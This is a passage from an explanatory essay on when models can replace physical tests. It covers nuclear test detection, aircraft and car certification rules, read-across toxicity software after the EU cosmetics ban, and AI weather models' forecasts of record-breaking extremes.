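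Anderson and colleagues also describe a misleading check. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were adapting an image-recognition model to classify spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a signal change over time. They checked whether the model relied on the features an expert would use, which should appear as vertical stripes. The original model, trained on ordinary photographs, sometimes highlighted these stripes, but the researchers found that it had classified those spectrograms as curtains.

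A check like this can still be useful, since a model that didn't use the stripes would be suspect. But it compares the model with what experts expect to see, and if nobody has recorded that kind of test, their expectations are also predictions.

### The Nevada explosion of September 2026

Governments can also create new examples by running legal experiments that stand in for banned tests. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site. According to NNSA (2026), instruments recorded ground movement, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and samplers collected chemicals and radioactive tracers that the team had added. The agency will use the results to "validate scientific models and refine algorithms" for detecting low-yield nuclear explosions.

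For the seismic part, chemical explosives seem to be a good substitute. Khalturin and colleagues compared hundreds of chemical explosions with 26 nuclear ones and found no systematic difference in their maximum efficiency at producing seismic waves. The Nevada location is a more obvious weakness. The NNSA wants to recognise tests in other countries, and the difference between Nevada's rock and Semipalatinsk's misled American analysts about tests at Semipalatinsk. Seismologists now understand that difference well, but they still have to allow for the local rock at every site where they have no data from an explosion of known size.

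The NNSA said the experiment focused on the type of test that the United States has concluded China carried out in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western desert. In 2019 the US government had alleged that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out very small tests that broke the accepted standard. The following year the *Wall Street Journal* reported that China might be testing secretly, citing a State Department report. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* includes a podcast episode from that time describing this as "not quite what the report actually says". In February 2026 Tom DiNanno, an under secretary of state, made a more specific accusation, dating one test to 22 June 2020.

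By contrast, *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, describes the country's record as one of restraint, reliability and responsibility. The article marks 30 years since China announced its moratorium. Outside specialists have been cautious. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit* (Rombach and Wirth, 2026), an analysis from a German foreign policy institute, treats the accusation as unconfirmed and discusses what would follow if it proved true.

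The mistaken charges of the 1980s are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that this accusation is wrong. The Soviet Union never denied its explosions, and the dispute was over their estimated yield, which better calibration could correct. In China's case, the dispute is over whether there was a nuclear explosion at all. The NNSA's announcement gives the government's conclusion without the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the case rests on seismic signals and how much on other intelligence.

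China and the United States have privately discussed the suspected nuclear tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). An inspection at Lop Nur might produce better evidence, but the treaty that would allow one cannot take effect until both countries ratify it.

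## When regulators accept a model in place of a test

Aviation authorities and car safety programmes also decide when a calculation is good enough to replace a test, and unlike weapons laboratories, they publish their conditions. Much depends on how closely the new product resembles one engineers have already tested.

### Aircraft structures

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires an airliner's structure to carry its limit load, the largest load expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation. The structure must also carry 1.5 times that load, called the ultimate load, for at least three seconds without failing. Under EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* and the sections that follow it, a manufacturer may rely on analysis only for a kind of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise, it must run tests.

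Analysis and old test results are usually enough if a structure is nearly identical to those on which the manufacturer validated its methods. If it is less similar, the manufacturer normally adds limited testing. A new design typically needs new tests to limit and ultimate load, on large components or a nearly complete airframe. The manufacturer must justify classifying a structure as anything other than new.

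Even for a new design, much of the evidence comes from calculation. An airliner experiences far more combinations of speed, weight and manoeuvre than engineers could reproduce on the ground, and a test to ultimate load often bends the structure permanently. Engineers therefore test the most critical cases and calculate the others with a model validated by those tests.

Flight tests check a different part of the calculation, the size of the loads. A new type of aircraft generally needs such tests, but EASA does not expect pilots to go much beyond 80 percent of limit load, and the manufacturer extrapolates from there. EASA also lets the manufacturer calculate the effect of gusts without measuring them in flight, because nobody can produce a gust of a chosen speed. EASA therefore accepts some predictions for unmeasured conditions if the extrapolation is short or the test is impractical.

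If the flight measurements disagree with the model, EASA tells the manufacturer to look for the faulty part of the analysis instead of applying a blanket correction. For example, if the error changes with the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, engineers should revise the part of the model that accounts for that effect. The fusion modellers at Livermore had relied on a blanket correction to their X-rays, and the correction hid an error elsewhere.

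The hardest cases are designs that partly resemble tested ones. Under EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a draft of non-binding guidance, a model validated on birds striking metal panels needs new test data before anyone uses it for composite panels. But if an approved aircraft becomes heavier, its old model may still be valid for calculating the effect of the higher loads, perhaps with a few extra tests. EASA leaves that decision to engineering judgement, but suggests that the manufacturer and the agency could agree on a threshold for retesting, such as a calculated strain above 80 percent of the maximum allowed. It also warns that many minor changes can add up to a large one. The US weapons laboratories have the same worry about refurbished warheads, but an aviation authority, unlike them, can ask for another full test.

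The draft also requires evidence that the analysts are competent, because modern software makes it easy for inexperienced people to produce results that look right. Dave Kropaczek of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told Reuters Events that when two analysts use the same code for a complicated first-of-a-kind nuclear reactor design, they often get different answers because they choose different inputs and models.

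EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* shows that the agency was still reviewing comments on the draft in December 2025, more than five years after the draft came out. The strength rule itself is in force, and the United States has a similar one. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Proof of Structure* (2014), explains that manufacturers must test structures unless they have shown that analysis is reliable.

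### Cars, and predictions filed in advance

Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings, has stricter rules about timing. Under its *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025), in force since January 2026, a manufacturer first calibrates a model of the car's structure, seats, belts and airbags. It then simulates a set of crashes with an approved digital dummy and files the results at least two weeks before the physical tests. The manufacturer may not alter the model after filing the results.

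The manufacturer physically carries out two of the simulated crashes using a sled, which reproduces the forces of a crash on part of a car with dummies inside. If the model's predictions are close enough to the sled results, Euro NCAP counts the results of the other simulated crashes towards the car's rating, though nobody has performed them. Euro NCAP does not need access to the model.

A prediction has to pass two kinds of check. For the most important sensors, a standard score for how well the simulated signal matches the measured one must exceed 0.5. Euro NCAP also expresses the simulated and measured values of each injury measure as percentages of its limit for that measure, and the two must differ by less than 30 percentage points. Suppose the limit for a measure is 50 and the dummy on the sled records 35, which is 70 percent of the limit. A simulation that predicted 25, or 50 percent,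 would pass, but one that predicted 19, or 38 percent, would fail. If the dummy recorded less than 25, Euro NCAP would not compare that measure. These tolerances are generous, so a model can pass even when its predictions differ considerably from the measurements.

A manufacturer whose model fails may be allowed to rerun the two simulations, but only if it shows that laboratory conditions differed from those it simulated. It may change only the dummy's starting position, the seat's initial shape, the position of the belts and the sled's deceleration record. It may not adjust the airbags or the materials. These limits prevent the repeated retuning that Oreskes and colleagues criticised among hydrologists.

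However, the filing date does not prove that the manufacturer didn't already know the result. Euro NCAP lets the manufacturer calibrate the model on earlier sled tests, and according to Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition and Injury Calculation* (2026), the manufacturer also supplies the validation test data. It could have run nearly the same crash privately before filing, in which case the comparison would not be a true test of prediction.

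Physical crash tests still decide most of the rating. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact* lists two kinds of barrier test alongside the sled tests and simulations. In *Crash Protection Side Impact* (2026), full-scale barrier and pole tests account for 27 of the 35 points. Simulations contribute to the other eight, which are for protecting a driver when the car is struck on the far side.

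So far the programme has used simulation mainly to examine more situations. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains that the 2026 revisions aim to make restraints work for a wider range of people and conditions. Car makers also hope to run fewer physical crash tests, and *Facilitating Virtual Testing at an Industrial Level by Simulation Data Management* (2026) suggests that those who follow the procedure can cut costs by doing so. Simulation can serve both aims if it replaces some of the crash tests in a company's own development work while Euro NCAP keeps its official ones.

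The programme is also collecting simulations with digital human bodies, but only for research, according to Euro NCAP's *Human Body Model Simulations in Frontal Impacts* (2026). Digital bodies are harder to validate than digital dummies. Engineers can put a real dummy on the sled and compare it with its digital copy, but they cannot deliberately injure a living person to check a digital body.

### Faster design and fewer tests

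AI can shorten the time it takes to design a product without reducing the number of tests the product needs. In June 2026 the NNSA announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that its laboratories had designed with AI and two supercomputers and made partly by 3D printing. According to NNSA (2026), developing it was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing. Scientists then dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a Utah test range, and will use the flight data to improve later systems.

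Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, writes that the vehicle's job is to measure the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. It has to fly to do this. A commercial AI model running on classified computers helped design it. If the agency's figures are right, the project is good evidence that AI can help engineers get to a test sooner. But the announcement doesn't compare the predicted flights with the measured ones, and without that comparison no one can judge whether later vehicles could manage with fewer flights.

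Suppose an ordinary project spends 42 months on design and manufacture and 6 months on flight tests. If AI makes design and manufacture seven times faster, they take 6 months, and the whole project takes 12 months instead of 48. Testing then takes up half the time instead of an eighth. Speeding up design and manufacture further could save at most another 6 months, because the tests would still take 6 months. An organisation that can design seven times as many vehicles may also want to fly more of them, which would increase the demand for tests.

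Sandia National Laboratories is developing a truck to carry nuclear weapons and materials on public roads. In August 2026 it reported the truck's second and last full-scale crash test. Engineers used rockets to drive the truck into a barrier, with mock weapons on board and nearly 500 instrument channels recording the impact (Lee 2026, *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes*). Jason Berger, who led the crash test work, said the team would use the data to build a simulation tool for analysing "many different crash environments".

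This could save many tests, since nobody will crash a new truck for every possible road accident. However, Euro NCAP asks for predictions before the crash, whereas Sandia plans no more full-scale crashes after building its tool. Unless its engineers calibrate the tool on one crash and hold back the other, they will have no independent full-scale result to check it against. They could still test parts of the truck separately.

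### The European ban on cosmetics tests

Aircraft and car makers can run another test when a regulator doubts their model, but cosmetics companies in the European Union often cannot, even though they must still show that their products are safe. The Union banned animal tests of finished cosmetics in 2004 and of their ingredients in 2009. Since March 2013 it has also banned the sale of cosmetics whose ingredients were tested on animals, anywhere in the world, to meet the cosmetics rules.

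The EU's ban on animal testing for cosmetics leaves a large body of animal data available. Companies may use results from before the ban took effect, and other laws may require animal tests for the many ingredients that are also used in other products. In November 2023 the EU's General Court ruled that REACH, the EU's general chemicals law, can require such tests even for an ingredient used only in cosmetics. Toxicologists predicting a new ingredient's effects therefore have much more data to work with than weapons designers in a country that has never tested a nuclear weapon.

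The main way to make such predictions is read-across, which *Managing evidence in food safety and nutrition* describes as estimating a substance's toxicity from the known properties of similar substances. The paper reports that read-across was the most common way for companies to avoid new animal tests after the first REACH deadlines in 2010 and 2013. Traditionally, an expert picked one or a few similar chemicals and argued that the new one would behave like them. *Making big sense from big data in toxicology by read-across* calls the method "intrapolation" because it fills gaps between known results.

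*Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)* (Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues, 2018) reports that software automated read-across for about 81,000 chemicals. The software describes each molecule by 881 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a certain kind of ring. It measures the similarity of two molecules by dividing the number of features they share by the number that occur in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 36, then 54 features occur in at least one, and the similarity is 36 ÷ 54, or 67 percent.

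For each chemical, the simpler of their two models finds the most similar toxic chemical and the most similar harmless one, then calculates the probability of a hazard from those two similarities. It works badly when chemicals with nearly the same structure have opposite effects. It made no prediction for uncertain cases, which were between 12 and 27 percent of the chemicals, depending on the hazard.

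The second model makes a prediction for every chemical. It uses the chemical's similarity to toxic and harmless chemicals for 74 hazards and other properties, along with any existing data on the chemical itself, so a skin test can help predict eye irritation. This is sensible, but the model may do worse on a new ingredient that nobody has tested for anything.

### Software against a repeated animal test

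To decide how accurate the software needed to be, Luechtefeld and colleagues compared pairs of animal tests of the same chemical and calculated how often the second result agreed with the first. Companies had registered many repeat tests under REACH, and laboratories had put two of the chemicals into rabbits' eyes more than 90 times each. For most hazards, a repeat test was much more likely to confirm a harmless result than a toxic one.

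They then hid a fifth of the chemicals at a time and had the second model predict their official classifications. The table compares the results for six hazards. For the animal tests, "toxic found" is the share of toxic results that a repeat test confirmed, and "harmless cleared" is the corresponding share of harmless results.

| Hazard | Toxic found, repeat animal test | Toxic found, software | Harmless cleared, repeat animal test | Harmless cleared, software |
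|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by mouth | 87% | 94% | 97% | 86% |
| Poisoning through the skin | 65% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Skin irritation or corrosion | 68% | 98% | 83% | 75% |
| Eye irritation | 75% | 99% | 92% | 70% |
| Skin allergy | 70% | 80% | 95% | 96% |
| Damage to genes | 51% | 76% | 97% | 92% |

*Predicting toxicity of chemicals*, a later summary by Thomas Hartung, one of the paper's authors, gives overall figures for the six most used tests. Repeat animal tests identified 69 percent of toxic substances, and the software identified 89 percent. The animal tests were better at identifying harmless substances, so the gap narrowed when Hartung averaged the scores for toxic and harmless substances, to 81 percent for the animal tests and 87 percent for the software.

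The software found more of the toxic chemicals in every row of the table, but in four of the six it also raised more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new ingredients irritate the eye. At the table's rates, the software would flag 99 of the irritants and 270 harmless ingredients. A rabbit test that agreed with earlier tests at the table's rates would flag 75 irritants and 72 harmless ones. A regulator who cares most about protecting the public might prefer the software, but a company that relied on it would give up many more usable ingredients.

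The comparison is also less direct than it looks in the table. Each animal test was checked against another single test, while the software was checked against an official classification, which experts had often based on several pieces of evidence. A classification is less erratic than a single test, so it is easier to predict. Luechtefeld and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the software's success. Some classifications also drew on read-across and other computer predictions, so in those cases the software may have been predicting the result of a method similar to its own.

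The two sets of chemicals also differed. Most of the repeatedly tested ones were harmless, but one of the software's main sources listed only positive findings, and 14,794 of the 15,760 chemicals in the data for the simpler eye model were hazardous. A program that called all of them hazardous would have been right 94 percent of the time. Separate figures for toxic and harmless chemicals would show that such a program fails on the harmless ones, but they cannot show how either method would have done on the other's chemicals.

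Hiding a random fifth of the chemicals mostly tests the software on substances similar to those it was trained on. This is like holding back the spring reading at 2 cm when the others run up to 3 cm. Duplicate entries can also raise the score, because a hidden chemical may have a copy in the training data. A high score is therefore good evidence that the software can fill gaps in the record, but weaker evidence that it can assess an unusual new molecule.

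Several authors had a commercial interest in the result, since two worked for ToxTrack and another for Underwriters Laboratories, which offered the software to customers. Mike Rasenberg, head of computational assessment at the European Chemicals Agency, called the paper a good initiative but said that "we can't yet do all toxicology with a computer" (quoted in Food Packaging Forum's *Computational method outperforms animal tests*). The software was trained mainly on animal test results, so even with a perfect score it would reproduce those results where people react differently.

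The software can still be useful. Regulators have to compare it with the animal tests as they are, which is expensive and not very repeatable. For common hazards with thousands of tested chemicals, the study makes a reasonable case that another animal test would often add little.

### What regulators have done since

When the paper appeared, a US government committee on alternatives to animal testing had begun a formal validation of the method. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* reports that Australia has since included the method in its chemicals legislation, and that the method's developers have added estimates of a chemical's potency, though nobody has validated them. Potency matters for cosmetics because a safety assessor cannot work out from a yes-or-no answer how much of an ingredient a face cream may contain.

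Other models have had mixed results. Cronin, Basiri and colleagues, in *The predictivity of QSARs for toxicity*, discuss a Japanese exercise that scored models on how well they predicted the results of a test for genetic damage. Their own model did poorly, even though toxicologists have plenty of data on this hazard.

In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies, a class of protein drugs, and for other drugs. It hopes to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. The proposed replacements include computer models of toxicity, but also other kinds of measurement, such as experiments on human cells and lab-grown miniature organs. The agency also wants companies to use safety data from countries where people have already taken a drug. Drug companies can also check predictions cautiously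 in clinical trials before they sell a medicine, whereas cosmetics usually reach the public without comparable trials.

The hazards that remain hard to predict are mostly those that develop slowly or deep inside the body. The nine hazards in the 2018 study did not include cancer or the effects of repeated exposure. Luechtefeld and colleagues named reproductive toxicity (harm to fertility or unborn children) as the main challenge their method did not yet cover. The European Union had set a later deadline for its sales ban where tests concerned repeated exposure, reproduction or how the body absorbs and processes a substance, because alternatives were scarce. It enforced the ban in 2013 although the alternatives were still incomplete.

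Skin and eye irritation happen where a chemical touches the body, but the slower hazards depend largely on how much of it gets into the blood, what the liver turns it into and how long it stays in the body. Two molecules with similar structures can differ in all of these. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* describes this as a long-standing weakness of read-across, and reports that chemicals grouped by their effects on cells often match in toxicity more reliably than chemicals grouped by structure alone. To form these groups, researchers first have to expose cells to each chemical and measure the response, which the cosmetics ban allows.

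## Weather forecasts of storms removed from the training data

When Luechtefeld and colleagues tested their toxicity software, they hid chemicals at random, so most of the hidden ones resembled chemicals still in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a harder test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed every strong tropical cyclone from an AI weather model's training data, then used the model to forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest class. Data exclusion leaves a similar gap in what an AI model is trained on.

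### Five training sets

The model, FourCastNet, is a neural network with no built-in physics equations. It takes 20 quantities that describe the global atmosphere, such as wind and pressure, and predicts their values six hours later. Repeating this step gives a forecast for several days. Sun and colleagues trained it on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts makes by combining observations with a physical model.

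The lower the air pressure at the centre of a cyclone, the stronger the storm. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). The researchers removed from the training data every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which roughly meant removing all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5.

Removing the strong cyclones took out a quarter of the training data, so the model might have done worse simply because it had less to learn from. To check this, the researchers made another training set with the same size and mix of seasons, but kept all the strong cyclones and removed other moments at random. They also made two sets that each left out strong cyclones from just one region, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

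The researchers trained five copies of the model on each of the five training sets and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. In ERA5, these storms had pressures below 970 hPa. Each copy forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

| Training data | Removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
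| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong cyclones | All strong cyclones, also a quarter of the data | Far too weak |
| None from the Western Pacific | About half of the strong-cyclone data | In that ocean, much better than with no strong cyclones |
| None from the North Atlantic | About a tenth of the strong-cyclone data | In that ocean, much better than with no strong cyclones |

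### What the model missed

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day. When the model was trained on the full data, or with data removed at random, nearly all 255 forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. When strong cyclones were removed from training, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then recovering very slowly. The pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, so anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm.

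The other storms followed the same pattern. When the researchers started the forecast a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the model predicted some of the first day's strengthening, but the strengthening then slowed sharply and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. That was about 8 hPa below the strongest tropical storms in the training data, and a Category 5 storm had to be at least 18 hPa below them. When the researchers started the forecast a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

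Testing on everyday weather would not have revealed that the version trained without strong cyclones would fail on the storms that do the most damage. It forecast global weather about as well as the other versions and did equally well on weak cyclones. It also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on all the data, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

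The random removal rules out a general shortage of data as the cause. Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model failed because its storms broke a physical law. In a real cyclone, the wind speed and the change in pressure with distance from the centre balance each other in a known way. The model's storms violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. However, the full version's storms violated it about as badly, and that version still forecast the strong storms well, so the violation doesn't explain the failure. The researchers concluded that the main cause was the lack of storms of similar strength in the training data.

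They tested only one model, which they chose because it was public and took relatively little computing power to train. They expected other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but said that other kinds of extreme weather might be easier to learn from weaker examples.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these did not help the model. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released as water vapour condenses. Their winds and pressures are also related differently, so the model learned little about tropical cyclones from the low pressures alone.

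Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped much more. A model trained without any strong cyclones from the Western Pacific still predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would strengthen. For 3 of the 13 storms, it did about as well as the model trained on the full data. The result surprised the researchers because the model's inputs implicitly include location, so it could have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain places.

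The evidence that forecasting skill transfers between oceans is good but incomplete. Removing the North Atlantic storms was a mild test, since about nine-tenths of the strong-cyclone data remained. Removing the Western Pacific storms was a harder test, but it also halved the number of strong storms in the training data. The forecasts may have become worse because the local storms were missing or because there were fewer strong storms overall. Separating these causes would have required removing the same number of strong storms at random from all oceans.

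A later test with storms removed from training gave a more hopeful result, but the task was easier. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that generates possible continuations of a Texas rainstorm from its first hours. The researchers excluded the 96 most extreme stretches of storm from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 continuations of each. For a typical excluded storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak intensity.

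However, Tsao and colleagues instructed the model to generate an extreme storm each time. A forecaster does not know in advance which storms will become extreme, and FourCastNet failed to predict this. Their test shows that a model can generate plausible storms somewhat beyond its training data on request, which is useful to an engineer designing flood defences, but not that it could have been used to warn Houston about Harvey.

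### AI forecasts of weather records

Removal experiments take a lot of computing because researchers have to train each version of a model from scratch. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) avoided retraining by testing existing AI models on days when the weather went beyond anything recorded at that place in that calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the main training period. They divided the world's land into cells about 28 kilometres across and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Many of these belong to the same event, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

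One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the leading physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were generally more accurate over all days, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking days at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken.

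Zhang said in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the AI models behaved "as if they had an implicit ceiling" on what they could predict. Physics-based models have no such limit, because the same equations apply whether or not the weather breaks a record. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

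### Why a perfect forecast can look too low

The growing errors are weaker evidence of a ceiling than they seem. GraphCast and similar models are trained to minimise their average squared error, which they do best by predicting the average of all possible outcomes. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a perfect forecast of this kind will look too low on days selected because they turned out extreme.

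Suppose that in some weather conditions the afternoon temperature is equally likely to be 36, 37, 38, 39 or 40°C. The best average forecast is 38°C, and its errors cancel out over many such days. Suppose also that the local record is 38.5°C and a researcher checks only the days that broke it. Those days reached 39 or 40°C, an average of 39.5°C, so the forecast looks 1.5 degrees too low. If the researcher keeps only days that beat the record by more than a degree, all of them reached 40°C, and the same forecast looks 2 degrees too low. The apparent error grows with the margin by which the record was broken, even though 38°C is still the best average forecast.

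This forecast would also never predict a record, although two days in five break one. A model that predicts averages could therefore produce both results that Zhang and colleagues took as signs of a ceiling: too few predicted records, and errors that grow with the margin by which a record was broken.

The argument does not explain why HRES, which gives one possible course of the weather instead of an average, did better on the record days. In the example, a single simulation that was equally likely to give any of the five temperatures, whatever the real temperature was, would also average 38 on the record days. HRES must have had some other advantage. It might have had better information about the coming weather, predicted extremes more readily, or benefited from the way the researchers scored it.

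Biegert, Zhang (who also led the earlier study) and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in the case of heat in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). They compared forecasts for 2022 from HRES and three AI models. HRES predicted about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred. It missed 47 percent of the real records, and 65 percent of those it predicted were false alarms. Aurora, a newer AI model, missed 73 percent, but only 29 percent of its predicted records were false alarms. A score calculated only from days with a real record leaves out the false alarms, so it favours HRES.

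When Biegert and colleagues used a score that penalised false alarms more heavily than misses, the AI models scored better on forecasts more than a few days ahead. Most of the difference came from how readily each model predicted extremes, and the forecasts contained about the same amount of useful information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) had found that the AI forecasts were usually more informative about extremes after every model received the same statistical adjustment. An emergency planner for whom a missed heatwave is far worse than a false alarm might still prefer unadjusted HRES.

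False alarms are not the whole explanation, because HRES predicted about the right number of cold and wind records and still had smaller errors on the days when they occurred. To address the objection about selection, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES again did better. That comparison depends, however, on which account of the weather the researchers treat as true.

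### Two reconstructions of the same weather

Most grid cells have no thermometer, so researchers usually check forecasts against a reconstruction. One is ERA5, which the AI models were trained on. Another is HRES-fc0, which consists of the starting conditions for each HRES forecast and comes from a newer version of the physical model, on a finer grid. The two differ most on extremes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted 622,799 record-breaking cases of heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 in both.

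In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0, as is usual. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every model against both ERA5 and HRES-fc0, on a coarser grid. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of two-day forecasts for 2020. Each pair of columns uses the same forecasts and selected records but takes the "true" value from a different reconstruction.

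| Model | Heat records, against ERA5 | Heat records, against HRES-fc0 | Wind records, against ERA5 | Wind records, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, the physics-based HRES has the largest error of the four models against ERA5 and the smallest against HRES-fc0. Its apparent advantage when each model is scored against its own reconstruction (0.87, compared with 1.42 for GraphCast) therefore depends on the choice of reconstruction. The order also reverses in the cases where both an AI model and HRES had forecast a heat record, so the earlier study's extra check does not settle which model is better for heat. For wind, HRES has the smallest error on observed records whichever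 reconstruction is used, so the wind results are stronger evidence against the AI models.

### Newer models that forecast a range

Newer AI models are probabilistic, meaning they produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. Such a model can give a record a 20 percent chance even if its average forecast is well below that record. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they train on the same data. Three papers from October 2026 tested some of these models, and two compared them with physics-based forecasts of heat records.

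Wessel and colleagues compared two such models with the European centre's set of 50 physics-based simulations over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 24 percent better than the simulations at predicting whether a heat record would be broken, and the other AI model scored 21 percent better. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than all 50 simulations, while 9 to 17 percent were hotter than all of WeatherNext 2's forecasts.

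Some of this advantage came from correcting predictable errors in the physics-based forecasts. When the researchers used errors from 2018 and 2019 to adjust those forecasts, the share of records beyond the whole range dropped to between 9 and 16 percent, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. The adjusted forecasts still scored worse than WeatherNext 2 at predicting whether records would be broken.

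These results used HRES-fc0 as the truth. They were mixed against ERA5, so Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again did better on records, by 10 percent three days ahead and 19 percent three and a half days ahead. This is the best evidence that its advantage does not come from the choice of reconstruction, although both reconstructions also use the station data.

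Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four probabilistic AI models, using ERA5 as their main reference. For heat records two days ahead, the AI models scored 18 to 34 percent better than the physics-based simulations. The advantage grew to between 55 and 62 percent for temperatures far beyond the old record, whereas a ceiling on the AI forecasts would suggest that it should shrink. But there were only 28 such cases, and the physics-based simulations predicted them about eight times as often as they happened, so much of the AI models' advantage came from avoiding false alarms.

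For WeatherNext 2, about 99 percent of the improvement on ordinary heat records came from days when no record was broken, and its forecasts for days when one was broken were about 3 percent worse. Forecasting that a record won't be broken takes real skill, but the dispute is about whether the models can forecast the days when one is. The results for cold are stronger evidence for the AI models. For the most extreme cold, all four did better than the physics-based simulations on the cases that occurred, and WeatherNext 2's score was roughly twice as good. Results for wind were less consistent.

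*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the position better than the physics-based simulations for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the physics-based simulations came closer. FGN may have underestimated them because it learned mainly from ERA5, in which cyclone winds are also too weak, rather than because it failed to extrapolate.

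*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies that November and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better. Its formal review excluded preprints, so the conclusion does not account for the October papers, which give good reason to think it is out of date for heat.

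### A local record and a missing kind of event

An event can break a local record without being a kind of event that is absent from the training data. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than it had been in any July from 1979 to 2017. Twelve hours ahead, every physics-based simulation predicted temperatures that were too low, while the AI models gave a substantial chance to temperatures near the real one. But the AI models had trained on data from the whole world, including other European heatwaves and many places where such heat is common. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that a local record may resemble conditions that a global model has learned from elsewhere.

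Some of the records may not have exceeded the temperatures in the model's training data for the same place. Wessel and colleagues counted any temperature above the 1979 to 2017 maximum as a record. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the public 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. If both teams used that version, its training data could have included a day in 2019 that was hotter than a "record" set at the same place in 2022.

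The October papers therefore show that AI models can forecast local records, at least for temperature. They do not overturn the removal experiment, in which the training data had no storms of that strength anywhere in the tropics. They fit well with the other half of that experiment, in which strong cyclones in one ocean helped the model forecast those in another. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case from 2024, when GraphCast predicted unprecedented rainfall in Dubai well, perhaps because comparable storms had occurred in other regions. By contrast, Messori and colleagues describe an AI model that forecast cold spells in Europe and Asia three to four weeks ahead but did worse on one with an unusual wind pattern, which had few precedents in its training data.

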